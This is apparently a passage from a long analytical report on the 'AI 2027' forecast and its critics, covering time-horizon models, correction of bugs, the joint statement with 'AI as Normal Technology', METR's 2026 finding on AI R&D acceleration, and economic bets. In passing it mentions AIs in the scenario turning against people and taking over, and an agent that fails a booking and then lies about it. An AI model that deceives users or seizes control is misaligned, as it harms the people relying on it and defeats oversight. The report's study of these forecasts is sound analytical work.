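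| | Lifland: 10 years | Jurkovic: 1.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 10 |
| Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 45 months |
| Time if each doubling takes 10% less than the last | 37 months | 29 months |

The model then adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. It also shortens the timeline to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way. Across thousands of simulations with randomly varied inputs, Lifland's median date was August 2027.

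Lifland put more trust in the second model, which gave him a median of December 2028. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and adds the estimated time to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. Lifland's median guess was three months for learning to handle large codebases and six for working without automatic feedback. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch put those gaps at 11 and 18 months. Nobody could check these guesses against data, because they concerned abilities that no AI had yet.

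### A curve that reaches infinity

The superexponential curve has an odd property. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, all of them together take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, an endless series of doublings fits into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. After t months it is

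15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where the exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. The formula breaks down after 45 months. When the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, the answer was a complex number.

In the model, the starting time horizon has no effect on the date when the horizon becomes infinite. Peter Johnson, a reader who examined the code, cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though its median moved to 2035. The AI 2027 team summarized his objection as a complaint that, under the model, even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to AGI within a few years.

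Johnson's change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years on a steady exponential. They delay Lifland's ten-year horizon by only eight months on the superexponential curve, because the last doublings take almost no time.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, argues that Johnson should have changed the doubling time as well. If doublings get easier as AI improves, an AI with a much shorter horizon must be at an earlier, slower part of the curve. By that rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need 16 years for its first doubling and would no longer pose a threat.

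That resolves the nanosecond problem, but the date of infinity still depends entirely on two numbers, the first doubling time and the 10% by which each later one shrinks. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, infinity would come after 90 months, and at 15% it would come after 30. The April forecast treated the 10% as known exactly. Lifland added uncertainty about it in an update the following month.

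The April forecast also gave little reason for choosing a superexponential curve. One argument was that people seem to find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, doubted that this held for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of year-long projects. Another argument was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland dropped the argument.

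The AI Futures Project made a better case in its December reply. METR measures a task by how long people need to do it, so an AI that reliably does every task people can do, however long, has an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so horizons must grow faster than exponentially at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. The AI Futures Project also argued that long projects depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, and that an AI good enough at these for a one-year project needs to improve little to do a two-year one.

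But the argument from infinity doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend, and a bend that starts in 2035 would not support a forecast for 2027. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks or months, well beyond the 15-minute tasks AI could handle in early 2025. He also estimated how hard various doublings of task length were before checking what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that between hours and weeks, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and between weeks and years, about 30% less. By those estimates, the model's curve rose too steeply at first and too gently later.

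### The fit to past data

titotal published his critique on June 19, 2025. Much of it concerned how poorly the model matched the past. He fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted them closely. One was the superexponential, which reached infinity by 2030. The other was a curve of his own that gave a horizon of only a few months at that date. He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and endorsed none of them:

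| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% faster | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Superexponential from the forecast, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| titotal's own curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
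| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The AI Futures Project wrote that this part of titotal's critique would have been "very at home on our own blog". It replied that data this sparse should not constrain a forecast much, so the choice of curve has to rest mainly on conceptual arguments. Both sides therefore agreed that METR's data were not enough to choose 2027 over other years. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commentary on the dispute, welcomed the challenge but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with the past.

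He also ran the model backwards in time, which exposed a mistake. The model assumes that AI was already speeding up algorithmic research by a factor of 1.1 in 2025, and Lifland's median estimate of the factor when a superhuman coder arrives was 8.5. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of the two, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Extended backwards, this rule gives factors below 1, which would mean that AI once slowed research down.

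Lifland had meant to apply the rule only to the part of the factor above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point. The code had therefore greatly exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before a superhuman coder. Fixing the error made the median date nine months later.

The correction also made the superexponential curve fit METR's older data better and the exponential curve fit it worse. The AI Futures Project attributed the good fit largely to luck, because nobody on the team had run the model backwards in time before publishing it.

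titotal found a similar problem in the second model. Its write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used that curve. Each forecaster had typed in a personal estimate of when AI would match the best people. titotal at first wrote that the write-up left these estimates out, then found them in a table and apologised. The team agreed that it should have explained the step better.

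### The published graph

A graph on the scenario's website was harder to defend. It showed a curve that passed through METR's measurements and reached a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it online. When new OpenAI models landed near the curve, both presented this as support for their forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call".

Neither of the forecast's models had produced that curve. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose results would have made the fit look worse. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only "meant to give a rough sense" of the model.

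The team apologised, and later found another bug, which had made the curve bend more sharply than the caption described. But it argued that the graph had understated its case, because the curve ran above the model's typical path in 2025, so an AI that landed on the curve had done better than the model expected. That is true, but as the AI Futures Project acknowledged, the new results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling. They hardly showed whether the doublings were getting faster, which was the disputed part of the forecast.

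### What the corrections did to the date

Lifland replied in a comment on titotal's post the day it appeared. He thanked titotal, promised him $500, and called the forecast "(unfortunately) the world's state-of-the-art". He first wrote that the critique was not strong enough to move the team's overall median much, then edited the comment to say it might be.

The median of Lifland's simpler model eventually moved by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029. Changes that Johnson suggested or inspired moved it to February 2029, mostly by accounting for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. Fixing the bug that titotal found added the other nine months. The model's estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project called corrections of this size normal in a young field and paid Johnson $500 too.

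A 30% chance is high enough to take seriously, but it comes from the same uncertain choice of curve. titotal objected most strongly to people "basing life decisions" on such a model, and recommended plans that would work however AI develops. The AI Futures Project replied that nobody can avoid the question of when AGI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a lot now for a career that AGI might cut short, and going ahead without considering this amounts to betting that AGI is far off. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on LessWrong, adds that extreme uncertainty is a reason to plan for the possibility of early AGI, which most people don't do.

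They disagreed less on this point than it seemed. A student who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before graduation and one who gives it 30% might both sensibly enrol. The student needs to know whether the chance is negligible, and titotal did not show that it was. He did show that the model added little to the authors' own judgement, because they had chosen the shape of the curve and most of the numbers by intuition. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

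On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single new one. *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old forecast, largely because the team now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. The team kept the superexponential curve, in which each doubling is now about 8% easier than the last.

### Marcus on long shots and vivid fiction

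Gary Marcus received a draft of "AI 2027" but read only a little of it. After publication, he criticized the story more than the mathematics. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), he called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He welcomed its aim of getting people to act and found its timeline appendix thoughtful. But he argued that the appendix showed only that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, while the story also depended on AIs acquiring drives of their own and turning against people.

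Marcus described the plot as a series of long shots, any one of which could delay or stop everything after it. Agent-1 had to be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, at a time when AI agents still made frequent mistakes. Agent-2 had to improve daily using AI-generated data. That works in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but nobody knows how to generate reliable data on, say, a drone war between India and Pakistan. Marcus supposed that there were eight such steps, each with an independent 5% chance of happening. The chance of all eight is then 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion.

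The figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence, which Marcus said he made for simplicity. In the story, each AI helps to build the next, so an early success makes the later ones much more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.7^7, or about 0.4%, a hundred million times higher than his figure. Marcus was also calculating the chance of one particular story, and an AI takeover could happen without most of its details.

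Marcus made a stronger point about how vivid stories affect readers. He mentioned an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described a politically active woman called Linda and asked people what she probably did now. Many thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail made the description more convincing even though it made it less probable. "AI 2027" has hundreds of such details, including the committee's 6–4 vote, and readers can easily think that each one makes the forecast stronger.

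Marcus also thought the scenario would speed up the race it warned about. He argued that presenting AGI as imminent helped companies such as OpenAI raise money, and that the plot about China gave hawks in both the US and China a reason to spend more. He named no investor or official who had acted on the scenario, but Vice President JD Vance said he had read it, so Marcus had reason to worry about its influence.

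### One path or a best guess

In response to complaints about the date, the team said that a scenario has to follow one path, and that it had picked roughly the most likely year instead of the median, the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

The two kinds of date differ partly because many things can delay AI and few can speed it up. The AI 2027 team gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. Each is unlikely to happen, so a story about the most likely course of events would leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A scenario built from the most likely event at each step will therefore usually have earlier dates than its authors expect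 overall.

That is a sound reason for the gap, but the team could have made the gap much clearer. It put 2027 in the title and called the scenario "our best guess" on the front page. The website had no note explaining the difference until November 22, 2025.

By then the team's dates had moved back, and Marcus claimed vindication. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. Krishnan's reaction suggests that at least one official had taken the scenario for a prediction. Marcus also wrote that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was", but a later median can't support such a definite claim, because a forecaster whose median moves from 2028 to 2030 still thinks 2028 is possible.

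### Bets and bounties

The $500 payments came from an offer the team made, with no closing date, when it published the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team would pay $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast enough that it would have written the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The team also wanted to bet with anyone who disagreed about a forecast.

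Many people proposed bets, but the AI 2027 team found that most depended on whether AI would start improving itself explosively in 2027 or 2028. Twenty such bets would all be won or lost together, so taking them would be like taking one bet twenty times the size. The team asked instead for bets on what would happen if such an explosion occurred, which would test the rest of the scenario.

The "AI 2027" team had confirmed two bets within weeks of publication. In one, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that by April 2028 "AI 2027" would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. Kulveit will pay $800 if he is wrong and receive $100 if he is right, so he needs an 89% chance of winning to break even. The team nevertheless joked on its blog that it was "basically giving money away to Jan". Some combination of Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, the forecaster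 Daniel Eth and the three best AIs at the time will judge the result.

Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, bet $100 at even odds that no AI would meet the definition of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. The judge is Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel. The team's chance of winning was better than even under its simpler model in April 2025, and lower after the corrections. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone as mid-2028, about six months before the bet's deadline.

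## The joint statement of November 2025 and the evidence of 2026

While the "AI 2027" team was repairing its timeline model, three of its members were writing a statement with Narayanan and Kapoor. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, where Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which the two camps strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a list of agreements, the others edited it, and the six published eleven points in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

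### What the two teams agreed

Much of the agreement depends on how the six defined "strong AGI". They meant something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and that does virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply.

They then agreed on two conditional claims. The first is that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. People whose tasks it takes over will probably be able to switch to others, firms will adopt it gradually, and automating one part of AI research will speed up the research overall, "but not dramatically so", because something else will become the bottleneck. The second is that the world will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.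 The "AI 2027" team added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

Because both claims are conditional, someone who gives strong AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and someone who gives it a 2% chance can sign them without changing their minds.

The six also made some forecasts with dates:

- It is "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system, with no tuning for particular tests, will match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
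- None of them would be "that surprised" if AI at the end of 2029 still couldn't reliably carry out a request such as "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

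As worded, the first two forecasts are compatible with almost any outcome. The first said only that the benchmarks might not survive until 2030, and the second didn't promise that AI would still make mistakes booking flights in 2029. The flight example still shows what the six meant by reliability. A travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't send a customer to London by mistake, whereas an AI might get lost on the website, book nothing and then lie about it.

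The third forecast is testable, and the part about science may already be wrong. OpenAI's model produced hundreds of new mathematical results in October 2026, more than two years before the date in the statement. Whether it discovered them "independently" depends on how much people helped, which the company has not disclosed. Both teams signed this forecast, so if it is wrong, capabilities have grown faster than either team expected.

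The statement showed more agreement on policy than the two teams had noticed earlier in 2025. All six wanted independent audits of advanced systems during and after training, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise inside governments. They thought that current AI should not have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They agreed that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it too. They also agreed that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, though they disagreed about whether it could happen.

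They left these questions open:

| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will strong AGI arrive within ten years? | More likely than not | They don't expect it soon, because building it requires slow feedback from the real world |
| What do benchmark scores show? | Less than they seem to, but tests of AI research are important evidence | Little about jobs, many of which people will do better than AI for at least 50 years |
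| When will AI stop failing at simple tasks? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| What follows if AI automates AI research? | An explosion of capabilities | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold it back |
| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Only while it is fairly weak | Other controls will help to manage it |

### Grading the scenario's first nine months

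In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each of 15 numerical predictions they estimated a pace, which was 1 if reality had moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 if it had moved half as fast. Seven of the predictions concerned computing power, so they combined the results by category to keep that subject from dominating. This gave an overall pace of 58% to 66%, or "roughly 65%". Weighting every prediction equally would have made their forecast look better, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

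The individual results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives on the scenario's date, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the faulty graph that the team had published.

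Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions held up. AI agents impressed people in demonstrations, bungled tasks in practice, and still found a place in many companies. But the scenario's leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real lead was two months at most. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog also pointed out that OpenBrain works with a powerful model for months before the public sees it, whereas by early 2026 companies seemed to be releasing their best coding agents after about a month. One of the scenario's authors agreed. A shorter delay makes a secret intelligence explosion harder, although OpenAI's October results came from an unreleased model.

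The scenario starts in April 2025, and its rapid part begins 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65% of that speed, the 21 months become 32, so the rapid part would begin in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly from then on, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This conversion depends on the rapid part happening, which the grading does not test. A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts complained that "AI 2027" is two stories, one in which things carry on much as before until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Predicting the first story correctly is weak evidence for the second. Narayanan and Kapoor never predicted slow progress on benchmarks, so a pace of 65%, or even 100%, does little to show whether they or the "AI 2027" team are right.

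### Newman's objection and a misleading 17%

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, argued in *Is AI 2027 Coming True?* that the most important number, AI R&D uplift, was lost in the average. He took the grading to mean that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. He thought the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which aren't directly related to what AI can do in the real world.

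Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the team had graded itself harshly. He said it had overestimated in April 2025 how much AI was already helping. By the end of the year, that help had increased about as much as the team expected, but from a lower starting point, so "the whole line is shifted down".

An example with invented figures shows how this produces such a low score. Suppose the team thought uplift was 1.30 and would reach 1.60, but it actually started at 1.05 and reached 1.35. Uplift rose by the predicted 0.30, but someone who measures from the mistaken starting point sees a rise of only 0.05, from 1.30 to 1.35, which is 17% of the prediction.

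Lifland made the same point about the starting value but described the figure differently. He wrote that progress had been "17% slower" than predicted. He probably meant 17% of the predicted pace, since 17% slower would be 83% of that pace, which is hardly a low score. Newman thanked them both and added two corrections to his post.

Kokotajlo was right that 17% exaggerates the delay. If the part of uplift above 1 doubles every five months, as he later assumed, uplift takes only about four months to rise from 1.35 to 1.60. But Newman was right to focus on uplift, and his criticism showed how poorly anyone could measure it. Lifland called the team's value "an educated guess". The best study available when the team graded the scenario, a randomised trial by METR, had found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower in early 2025.

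### The 2026 revisions

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", moved their forecasts for strong AGI later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Their median dates were 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively when the scenario was published, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by the time of the joint statement.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed direction and shortened its timelines. Its forecasts now centred on the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

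Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change moved his forecast about six months earlier (4 × log₂ 3), which was roughly a third of his total revision.

The update in August relied less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a forecast based on AI companies' revenue and another based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, an automated coder needs an uplift of 20, and uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, the wait in months is

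5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Those are Kokotajlo's median values, and he put u at 2, which gives 21 months. The evidence on u ranged from METR's studies of programmers to a survey of Anthropic's own staff, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Wait | Automated coder arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's result | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
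| 1.2 | High end of METR's result | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |

Both ends of the range are uncertain. METR thought its own figures were too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. The survey's average is probably too high, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed. The doubling time is also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues derived it partly from a rise in reported uplift from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the 1.25 was a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the 4 was a geometric mean from a different survey.

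Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, and became slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The authors admitted in a footnote that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own values.

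They also graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. This figure isn't directly comparable with February's 65%, because they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had fallen far behind the scenario. They recorded two clear misses. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects into one, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026, and a survey found no rise in how much AI mattered to the public. They felt that people were talking about AI far more. A reader replied that this impression came from the people they spend time with, and one author conceded that outsiders should trust the survey over the team's impressions.

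Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed by about as much as before. Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that their biggest difference outside the model was probably "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading. When a reader asked why the two medians weren't converging as the dates approached, a team member admitted that this was causing "angst".

The same reader noted that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away, which puts it around the end of 2028. The joint statement had said that a very similar milestone would probably not arrive before 2029. By August 2026, Kokotajlo thought it had about an even chance of arriving before then, at least if nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

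### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence yet on whether AI speeds up its own development appeared on November 5, 2026. METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

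The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because earlier scores had understated Anthropic's models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3.

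Faster progress doesn't prove that AI caused the acceleration. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) pointed to a similar index on which progress became two to three times faster from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. A new training method can therefore produce a jump as large as the one METR found. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the new acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

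Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

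A rough calculation allows a comparison with "AI 2027". If the overall pace doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. The scenario's uplift figures cover only algorithms, or half of progress, so the uplift u satisfies

0.5 + 0.5u = 1.8

which gives 2.6. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the scenario's uplift at 1.9 for the end of 2026, and the scenario gives its Agent-2 model an uplift of 3 in January 2027. By METR's central estimate, then, Anthropic was roughly on the schedule of "AI 2027". But with the lower value that METR thought plausible, an acceleration of 1.3, the uplift is only about 1.5, and with the higher one it is 4.2. The same assessment allows for AI that is well behind the scenario and for AI that is ahead of it.

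The finding moderately favours the "AI 2027" team. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI researchers were nowhere near self-improvement, and in their AI as Normal Technology guide they acknowledged that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. Fourteen months later, AI seems to be contributing substantially to its own improvement, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

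However, both teams had agreed that partial automation would speed up research without a dramatic change, and a doubling can fit that description. An uplift of 2.6 is possible even if AI can't help at all with 38% of the work (1/2.6), while the uplift of the scenario's Agent-4 is possible only if that share is at most 2%.

Nobody knows how hard the remaining share will be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue in research and engineering, and identifies them as the difference between current AI and a system that could design its own successor. Lifland and colleagues reported preliminary, unpublished results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas. But those tests used questions with verifiable answers, which researchers rarely have when they choose a research programme.

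### How agents became useful without becoming reliable

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin, who recounts this, found no progress in those two months on the abilities that agents supposedly lacked, such as learning continuously on the job. He attributes the change to larger and better-trained models, which were less likely to get any single step wrong.

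Small gains in reliability per step can greatly increase how often an agent completes a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without an error 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. Its users will suddenly find it worth delegating to, which is consistent with the "AI 2027" team's view that progress can be continuous and still feel abrupt. But one task in ten still fails, so a company can't yet stop checking the work, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

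METR's time horizons can also obscure how consistently models fail some tasks. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure them. But the headline figures are for a 50% success rate. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that models always complete about a third of tasks at that success rate, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. Ten attempts would then raise the success rate only to about two thirds, whereas they would almost guarantee success if each attempt had an independent 50% chance.

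Wiblin also cautioned that METR's tasks come from software, where a program can check the result and companies have concentrated their training. METR bases a task's length on how long it takes people who have never seen the code, and an employee who knew it well might need a tenth of the time. Agents still struggled in less tidy settings, such as a real café and a shop with AI managers. These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that benchmarks exaggerate how easily AI can take over a job. They are weaker evidence for the claim that people will keep outperforming AI in many jobs for 50 years, since agents went from unreliable to useful in a couple of months.

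### Observations that would separate the two accounts

Narayanan and Kapoor seem not to have announced any change of view in 2026. They had planned to finish a book on their framework late in the year and to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform a field. Their theory is about AI's effects, not its capabilities, so the year's most impressive results, including those in mathematics, gave them no reason to change their minds.

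Newman went further and wrote that the two views' predictions do not diverge until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that this would make all earlier evidence useless, and Newman softened the claim to say that they do not diverge "much". Lifland expected plenty of evidence before strong AGI but no "obvious smoking guns", and worried that people would not change their minds without them.

The trend in AI R&D uplift may be the best early test. One reader of the joint statement in Asterisk imagined AI taking over 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research while people still supply the creative ideas. Even if AI did 70% of the work instantly, the uplift could not exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. With computing power growing as usual, overall progress would level off at just over twice its old pace, about what METR estimated for Anthropic in October. If METR repeats its assessment in a year or two and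 still finds a doubling, Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks will look real. If it finds progress five times as fast, AI must be doing at least 90% of the research, including much of the part that requires judgement.

The same reader proposed testing whether an AI can learn to handle complicated travel bookings from ten examples instead of 10,000, which requires no access to an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong AGI to need long experience of the real world, so an agent that mastered one unfamiliar, untidy job after another from a handful of examples would be strong evidence against their view. If AI passes every benchmark in the joint statement by 2028 but still needs years of trial and error to learn each new job, the "AI 2027" team will have to explain why.

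## Bets on the economy

If AI matters mainly through its effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then figures on jobs, wages and output should be a better test of it than benchmarks. In February 2026 Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet of that kind, staking $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on February 14, 2029. He defined normal by 17 conditions, and Alexander would win if any one of them failed.

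DeBoer chose economic measures because anyone can look them up. *AI and the Economy*, by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes his argument that terms such as AGI and "the Singularity" have no scientific definition, so people can endlessly change what counts. He argued that if AI is about to revolutionise everything, the statistics should show mass unemployment, exploding productivity, collapsing pay for knowledge workers or something else on that scale. He also wanted attention. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes him as hoping to "get a little juice" from a bet instead of making the same points about AI again.

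The table lists all 17 conditions. The last column gives the estimated chance that each will hold, based on April 2026 prices in Manifold's market *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

| Measure | DeBoer wins only if | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | It is 18% or lower | 89% |
| Labour force participation, ages 25–54 | It is 68% or higher | 87% |
| Official occupational categories | None has lost half its jobs | 71% |
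| GDP after inflation | It is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Nonfarm labour productivity | It has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| S&P 500 share index | It is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Consumer price inflation | It has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Median profit margin in the Fortune 500 | It is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
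| Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | It is 65% or less | 91% |
| Jobs in professional and business services | They have fallen by at most 35% | 87% |
| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers combined | They have fallen by at most 45% | 85% |
| Median real wage in computer and mathematical jobs | It has fallen by at most 60% | 92% |
| Extra pay of college graduates over people with only high school | It is 30% or more | 87% |
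| Gini coefficient (0 means equal incomes, 1 means one person has everything) | It is below 0.60 | 92% |
| Top 1%'s share of income | It is below 35% | 85% |
| Top 0.1%'s share of wealth | It is below 30% | 87% |
| Median household income relative to the mean | It has fallen by at most 40% | 89% |

An economy could change enormously and still pass most of these tests. For example, GDP could grow by 10.5% a year for three years, share prices could triple, and unemployment could quadruple from its 2024 average of 4.0%.

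The productivity condition is much tighter. Productivity growth of 6.3% a year would break the three-year limit, and a single year above 8% would also break the condition. Output is roughly productivity multiplied by hours worked, so for GDP to reach its ceiling without breaking the productivity limit, Americans would have to work about 12.5% more hours (1.35/1.20). An AI boom would almost certainly break the productivity condition first.

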